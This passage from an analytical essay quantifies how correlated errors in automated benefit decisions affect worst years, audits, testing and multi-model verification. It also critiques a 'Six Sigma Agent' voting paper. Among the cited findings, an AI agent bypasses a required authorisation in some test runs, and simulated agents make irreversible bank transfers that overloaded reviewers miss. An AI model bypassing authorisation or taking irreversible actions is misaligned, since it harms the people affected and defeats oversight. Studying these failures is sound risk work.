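Correlation between errors doesn't change the average number of errors or, if every wrong decision does the same damage, the average damage. In that case, an agency that wants to do as little harm as possible should choose the system with the lowest per-case error rate, however bad its worst years are. A limit on harm in the worst year could increase average harm, because it might lead the agency to reject a system that is better on average.

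### Whether spread matters when the average is the same

Economists have discussed this question for fatal accidents. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions with the same expected number of deaths. Its examples support opposite preferences. Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person's risk is the same whether or not they fly together, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others. Cass Sunstein compared a problem that is certain to kill 200 people with one that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. He would give priority to the second, because losing two thirds of the American population is far more than a million times as bad as losing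 200 people.

Most surveys do not find catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show aversion and three are mixed. Many people would rather take a gamble that might kill nobody but could kill more than accept a smaller number of certain deaths. In one of the exceptions, the 1982 study *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, most people preferred the certain death of one unidentified person to a small independent risk for everyone, which could kill several. The survey questions are hypothetical, though, and most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths.

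A steady total can also be unfair. If the same 1,000 claimants got a wrong decision every year and nobody else did, the yearly total would never vary. Spreading the risk equally over a million claimants is fairer, but the total then varies. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion conflicts with equal risk when risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends his proof to correlated risks. It shows that for two people with fixed individual risks, more correlation always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic, but adds that it isn't obvious that society should be averse to catastrophe.

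A general dislike of disasters is therefore a weak reason to limit the worst year. A better reason would be that harm is not proportional to the number of errors.

Limited capacity for repair is the clearest example. Suppose the benefit agency can reopen 2,000 wrong decisions a year. If errors are independent and average 1,000 a year, it almost never runs out of capacity. With the same average but an error correlation ρ of 0.001 in the beta-binomial model, it runs out in about 14% of years, and an average of 135 errors a year have to wait. Correlation then raises average damage by about 14% if an error that waits does twice the damage of one repaired promptly, and more than doubles it if the error does ten times the damage. This answers the objection on its own terms, because correlation raises expected harm.

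Insolvency works the same way for a company that owes compensation. If the company can pay 5,000 victims a year and a once-a-century defect causes 10,900 errors, 5,900 people go unpaid. That is an average of 59 a year, compared with none if errors are independent. The argument is weaker for a national government, which can borrow. Australia, for example, could afford its A$1.2 billion Robodebt settlement.

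Irreversible harm is a reason to require a lower error rate p, because nobody can repair the damage. It is a reason to require a lower correlation ρ only if a mass loss destroys something that a single loss wouldn't, such as every backup copy of the same record. Otherwise, a system that permanently deletes an average of 1,000 people's records a year causes the same average loss whether the deletions happen separately or together.

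Harm can also grow faster than the number of errors. Relatives and food banks may support one family that wrongly loses its benefits, but not 10,000 families in the same month. If harm grew with the square of the yearly number of errors, raising ρ from 0 to 0.001 would double the average harm. Nagaraj and Lee similarly argue that risk grows faster than the volume of work once human reviewers are overloaded. But harm can also grow more slowly than the number of errors. Ten thousand errors with one cause may be easier to correct than 10,000 unrelated ones, because a single program can find and reverse them all.

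The objection therefore holds when harm is proportional to the number of errors, but not when repair capacity is limited, as it usually is at an agency with a fixed staff.

### Solving for the error rate

If the agency can repair 2,000 errors a year, it might require that the 1-in-200 year have no more than 2,000. With independent errors, the worst year lies 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected number of errors, M, must satisfy

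M + 2.58√M = 2,000.

The solution is about 1,890, which allows an error rate of 0.19%. With correlated errors, the allowable rate depends on how the correlation changes as the error rate falls. The correlated rows below all start from the earlier example, in which p is 0.1% and ρ is 0.001.

| Model | What stays fixed as p falls | Highest p allowed | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | Independence | 0.19% | 1,890 |
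| Beta-binomial | Standard deviation at 100% of the mean | 0.038% | 380 |
| Normal-threshold | Latent correlation at 0.065 | 0.029% | 290 |
| Beta-binomial | ρ at 0.001 | 0.009% | 90 |

The permitted error rate is five times lower than under independence in the second row and about 20 times lower in the last. The beta-binomial rows differ because they describe different kinds of improvement. Suppose better software for reading income documents halves the agency's errors in good and bad years alike. The standard deviation then halves along with the mean, so the worst year stays at 5.3 times the mean. That means p has to fall to 0.1% × 2,000/5,300, or 0.038%, and ρ falls in proportion to p.

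If ρ stays at 0.001 instead, finding one wrong claim raises the expected number of other wrong claims that year by about 1,000, however low p is. Lowering p therefore makes batches of errors rarer but not smaller. The error rate has to fall much further, to about 0.009%, before the 1-in-200 year contains fewer than 2,000 errors. At that rate, the model predicts no errors in 54% of years. Few real systems would behave like that, so 0.009% is better read as a cautious limit than as a forecast.

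The correlation can even rise as the error rate falls. In the earlier example of a defect that strikes once a century, eliminating every other error would lower p from 0.1% to 0.01% but raise ρ from about 0.001 to about 0.01. Before an agency sets a required error rate, it therefore needs to know which errors its improvements remove. Comparing bad years before and after an improvement would show this, but few systems have run long enough to have had several.

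### People who make twice as many errors

The agency's human staff may never have met the limit of 2,000 errors. Suppose its caseworkers have an error rate of 0.2% and an error correlation (ρ) of 0.000001. They make 2,000 errors in an average year and about 2,160 in the worst. A system with half the error rate and a ρ of 0.001 makes 1,000 errors in an average year and 5,300 in the worst.

The system still does better in about six years out of seven. Whether its bad years outweigh that depends on how much harm delay does. If the agency can repair 2,500 errors a year, the caseworkers stay within that capacity, while the system exceeds it in 8% of years and leaves an average of 82 errors a year waiting. But the system makes 1,000 fewer errors a year, so the caseworkers are the better choice only if an error that waits does more than about 13 times as much damage as one repaired promptly.

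The comparison is sensitive to the values of ρ, which are assumptions. Under the beta-binomial model, the system would also have the better worst year if its ρ were below about 0.00012. The rough estimates of ρ from rewording models' instructions ranged from 0 to 0.006, so we can't tell from them whether a real system's ρ would be below that threshold.

The caseworkers would have a ρ of 0.000001 if 1,000 people each decided 1,000 claims and their error rates varied independently from year to year, each with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points. But caseworkers do share causes of error, and estimates of ρ from the yearly records of SNAP, the American food assistance programme, range from 0.000006 to 0.001 at an error rate of 0.1%. If the agency's caseworkers had a ρ above about 0.00045, their worst year would be worse than the system's. At a ρ of 0.001, their worst year would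 have about 7,400 errors. The agency should therefore compare the yearly error totals of its caseworkers and the software, as far as it has them.

### Limits on reach and detection time

Under a common shock, a lower baseline error rate barely changes the worst year. In the once-a-century example, eliminating all 900 ordinary errors would cut the annual average by 90% but lower the worst year's total only from 10,900 errors to 10,000.

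Efforts to lower the baseline can even make the worst year much worse. In the earlier example, each update has a 1-in-1,000 chance of introducing a serious defect. Suppose the defect spoils 1% of the year's claims. With one update a year and 900 ordinary errors, the worst year has about 980 errors. Monthly updates might halve the ordinary errors to 450, and the average total would fall from 910 to 570. But the chance of a defect each year would rise above 1 in 200, so the worst year would have about 10,500 errors.

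To limit the damage from a defect, the agency has to limit how many decisions it can spoil. Call the share of decisions that the defect makes wrong while it is active its reach. The number of extra errors is

volume × reach × detection time in days/365.

At a million claims a year, a defect that causes errors in 5% of claims for 30 days adds about 4,100 errors. If the agency can repair 2,000 errors and 900 of those are ordinary ones, it can repair only 1,100 from the defect. The table shows how long a defect can go undetected before it causes more than 1,100 errors.

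| Reach | Extra errors in 30 days | Longest tolerable detection time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82 | The whole year |
| 1% | 820 | 40 days |
| 5% | 4,100 | 8 days |
| 20% | 16,400 | 2 days |
| 100% | 82,000 | 10 hours |

Waymo's school bus fault took two to three months to detect, the shortest time among the four case reports. Even that would be too long for a defect with a reach of 1%.

A staged rollout limits how many claims a new defect can affect. If a new version decides only 1% of claims for its first 30 days, it handles about 820, and a defect with a reach of 5% causes errors in 41 of them. This works only if the agency checks those claims closely. If it relies on complaints, and one wrongly treated claimant in 100 complains, it will probably hear nothing and release the defect to everyone. If it audits all 820 claims, it should find about one ordinary error, so 41 would be obvious.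 Even a reach of 1% would add about eight errors and probably stand out. A reach of 0.1% would go unnoticed, but a defect that small causes only 1,000 errors in a full year.

Staged rollouts miss defects that appear only under conditions absent during the trial. A 30-day trial of the faulty Medicaid renewal systems would probably have shown no problem if it had run while states couldn't remove anyone from the program. Staging also doesn't catch a broken data feed, because a feed can break when no new version is being released.

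Random audits shorten the detection time for all of these. If the agency audits 1% of its decisions, about 27 a day, the defect causes about 100 errors, on average, for each one that an auditor sees, whatever its reach. If the agency stops the system when auditors find three errors among one week's decisions, a defect of substantial reach causes about 300 errors before the third one enters the sample, with a 0.5% chance of more than about 930. Ordinary errors would set off a false alarm about once in six years.

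These figures assume that auditors check each decision on the day the system makes it. With a reach of 5%, the defect causes 137 errors a day, so a two-week audit backlog would add about 1,900 errors and exceed the limit. Auditors must also judge cases by the law rather than by the system's specification, because Robodebt's software met its specification and still produced unlawful debts.

Capping the number of claims the system decides reduces the damage proportionally. If it decides half the claims, the same defect causes about 2,050 errors in 30 days instead of 4,100, though someone else has to decide the other half. A cap on refusals can also serve as an alarm. If the system normally refuses 10% of claims, about 274 a day, a defect that wrongly refuses another 5% would raise that to about 411. A rule that stops the system at 320 refusals a day would trigger on the first day, without anyone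 having to identify which refusals were wrong. But the rule would miss a defect that pays people too much, and a change in the mix of claims could trigger it when there is no defect.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Even a small per-case error limit can permit a lot of damage when errors are irreversible. Some of the AI agents in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation make bank transfers that nobody can reverse. Human reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they look at, but they have limited capacity and miss more when many actions need review at once. The chance that an irreversible transfer gets through never falls below about 0.00066 per session.

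At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 irreversible transfers, which would cost more than $50 million at the simulation's median of $80,000 each. Even a limit of 0.001 per session would permit 1,000 transfers. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that designers should make such transfers impossible for the agent rather than rely on a smaller limit.

They also prove that no amount of review can replace prevention, but the proof assumes this conclusion by treating irreversible harm as something review cannot affect. In the simulation, reviewers do block some of the transfers. The 0.00066 figure depends on the chosen 90% and review capacity, but whatever those values are, a per-case probability that looks negligible has to be multiplied by the volume before anyone can judge it.

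If a single irreversible event is intolerable, the agency needs a much lower error rate. In a year of a million decisions, a p of five in a billion gives an expected 0.005 events. This keeps the chance of any event at or below 0.5% whatever the correlation, because the chance of at least one event cannot exceed the expected number. Correlation even helps here, since it concentrates the same number of events in fewer years. Staying within a limit of 2,000 repairable errors, by contrast, requires a low ρ as well as a low p.

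### What testing can prove

The agency can test its system on cases with known answers before using it. If the system makes no errors in m independent test cases, the agency can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/m. This is the rule of three, which comes from solving (1 − p)^m = 0.05 for p. The table applies it to the error rates calculated above.

| Highest p allowed | Error-free test cases needed |
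|---|---|
| 0.19% | 1,600 |
| 0.038% | 7,900 |
| 0.009% | 33,000 |
| 0.0000005% (five in a billion) | 600 million |

A good system could still fail such a test. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 20% chance of getting through 1,600 cases without an error, so in practice the agency would run a larger test and allow a few errors.

Nobody can run 600 million realistic tests of a complicated system, and regulators in other fields don't ask for that. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which applies the rule of three to space habitats, notes that aviation guidance sets a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic conditions. Manufacturers demonstrate this by combining calculated probabilities with qualitative evidence about the design, rather than by flying a billion hours without failure. This approach depends on knowing how the parts can fail,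 which is harder to establish for a trained model than for a hydraulic pump.

The rule of three also requires independent test cases. Suppose the agency builds 33,000 test claims by writing ten variations of each of 3,300 real ones, and the system gets all ten variations of a claim either right or wrong. The effective sample is then 3,300, and an error-free result shows only that p is below 0.09%, ten times the intended bound.

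Running each test only once can also miss failures. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) examined AI agents that sometimes damage the records they work on. In every combination of model and task that produced damage, some runs were harmless. On one task, DeepSeek-V3.2 bypassed a required authorisation, which counted as damage, in four of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test run would miss the problem seven times out of eight, and an auditor would need about 23 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

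Even a large, careful test measures the system only as it is now. As with Tasche's loan defaults, adding more cases from the same year helps little. In the beta-binomial model with a ρ of 0.001, 33,000 error-free cases show only that the long-run p is below about 0.085%, compared with 0.009% if errors were independent. An error-free year of a million decisions would lower the 0.085% bound only to 0.043%.

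Testing is least informative about future shocks, because a test of today's version can't reveal a defect that a later update will introduce. The agency could apply the rule of three to updates instead of claims. But to show with 95% confidence that monthly updates introduce a serious defect in fewer than 0.5% of years, it would need about 7,200 updates in a row without one, which would take 600 years.

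Detection time is much easier to test. The agency can insert a fault into a copy of the system, send the copy's decisions to the agency's auditors, and measure how long they take to notice. A few such tests would provide direct evidence about one factor in the formula for extra errors, though only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to insert.

### Why extra checks disappoint

Another way to lower the error rate is to check each decision several times. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) calculates the benefit when the checks err independently. The odds that an answer is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Each check that accepts the answer multiplies these odds by the same factor, which is the rate at which the check accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If a check accepts every right answer and 30% of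 wrong ones, the factor is about 3.3, and five acceptances multiply the odds by about 410.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, drops the assumption of independence. He lets the chance that a check misses an error vary from one error to another, because some errors are more convincing than others. The errors that survive the first check are mostly the convincing ones, so the second check catches a smaller share of them. In his main example each check misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same error is 0.3. Applied to the benefit agency's 1,000 errors a year, his formula gives:

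| Number of checks | Errors left if checks are independent | Errors left with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 153 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 18 |

Assuming that the checks are independent underestimates the remaining errors by a factor of 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten. The first check catches 70% of the errors that reach it, the fifth 26% and the tenth 14%. If 100 of the 1,000 errors were ones that no check of this kind could catch, at least 100 would remain after any number of checks.

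Adding checks can make the surviving answers less reliable. In another of Han's examples, the checks also reject some right answers. Half of the answers are right at the start, and each check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of right answers among those that pass every check peaks at 79% with five checks and falls to 62% with 20. Fewer right answers than wrong ones are acceptable to nearly every check, so a long series of checks eliminates the right answers faster.

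Han chose these correlations and validated his method only on simulated data. He cites two findings that suggest real checks share errors. Tsui (2025) found that 14 openly available models missed, on average, 64.5% of the errors in their own work, but caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

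An agency can estimate the correlation for its own system by running the check twice on each of a set of known errors. These should be errors the system itself made, since a check may catch other errors well but miss many of these. Finding out whether some errors always escape takes far more data. In Han's simulations, a check that always missed a tenth of the errors looked almost the same after five runs per error as one that missed that tenth 97% of the time. The difference became clear with 50 runs.

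A check that shares a data source with the system can also miss the errors that cause the worst year. Suppose a check catches 70% of the agency's ordinary errors but relies on the same income register. If the once-a-century defect is a fault in that register, the check may catch none of the resulting errors. In that case, the annual average falls from 1,000 errors to 370, but the worst year falls only from 10,900 to about 10,300. A check that uses a different source, such as the claimant's own payslips, would reduce errors more in the worst year even if it caught fewer in ordinary years.

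*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a much more optimistic claim about correlation. It proposes having several language models answer each small task and vote. The target is 3.4 errors per million, the manufacturing quality standard called Six Sigma, and the paper claims that 13 models, each wrong 5% of the time, can reach it. It also states that 11 such models could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 between their errors. That can't be right, because models whose errors have a correlation near 1 fail together, so the vote would be wrong almost 5% of the time.

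Their own formula gives a very different answer. Let c be the correlation between two models' errors on the same task, p the error rate of one model, and P the error rate of the vote if the models err independently. Patel and colleagues bound the actual error rate of the vote by

(1 − c)P + cp.

For 13 models with a p of 5%, the binomial formula gives a P of about one in a million. The bound stays below the target of 3.4 per million only if the correlation c is at most about 0.00005. With 11 models, P is 5.8 per million, which misses the target even with no correlation. The paper's expression for the largest tolerable correlation is wrong because it gives 1 − c instead of c.

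Patel and colleagues put the correlation c between models from different families at about 0.08. With that value, their formula gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the target. The formula assumes that the models either all fail together or fail independently, which overstates the effect of small correlations. A beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives about 1,900 errors per million, but meeting the target would still require a c of about 0.004 or less, a twentieth of 0.08. Voting would still reduce errors from the 50,000 per million that a single model makes, but by a factor of roughly 13 to 26 instead of the 14,700 that Patel and colleagues report.

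The voting rule starts with five models and adds more only if fewer than three of them agree, so the vote ends if three give the same wrong answer. With independent errors, at least three of the five models are wrong on about 1,160 tasks per million. The extra models therefore can't bring the error rate down to 3.4 per million unless wrong answers rarely match.

The reported 3.4 errors per million is also predicted, not measured. An appendix explains that the error counts come from the binomial formula, which assumes independence. By the rule of three, confirming that rate by experiment would take about 880,000 independent tasks without an error.
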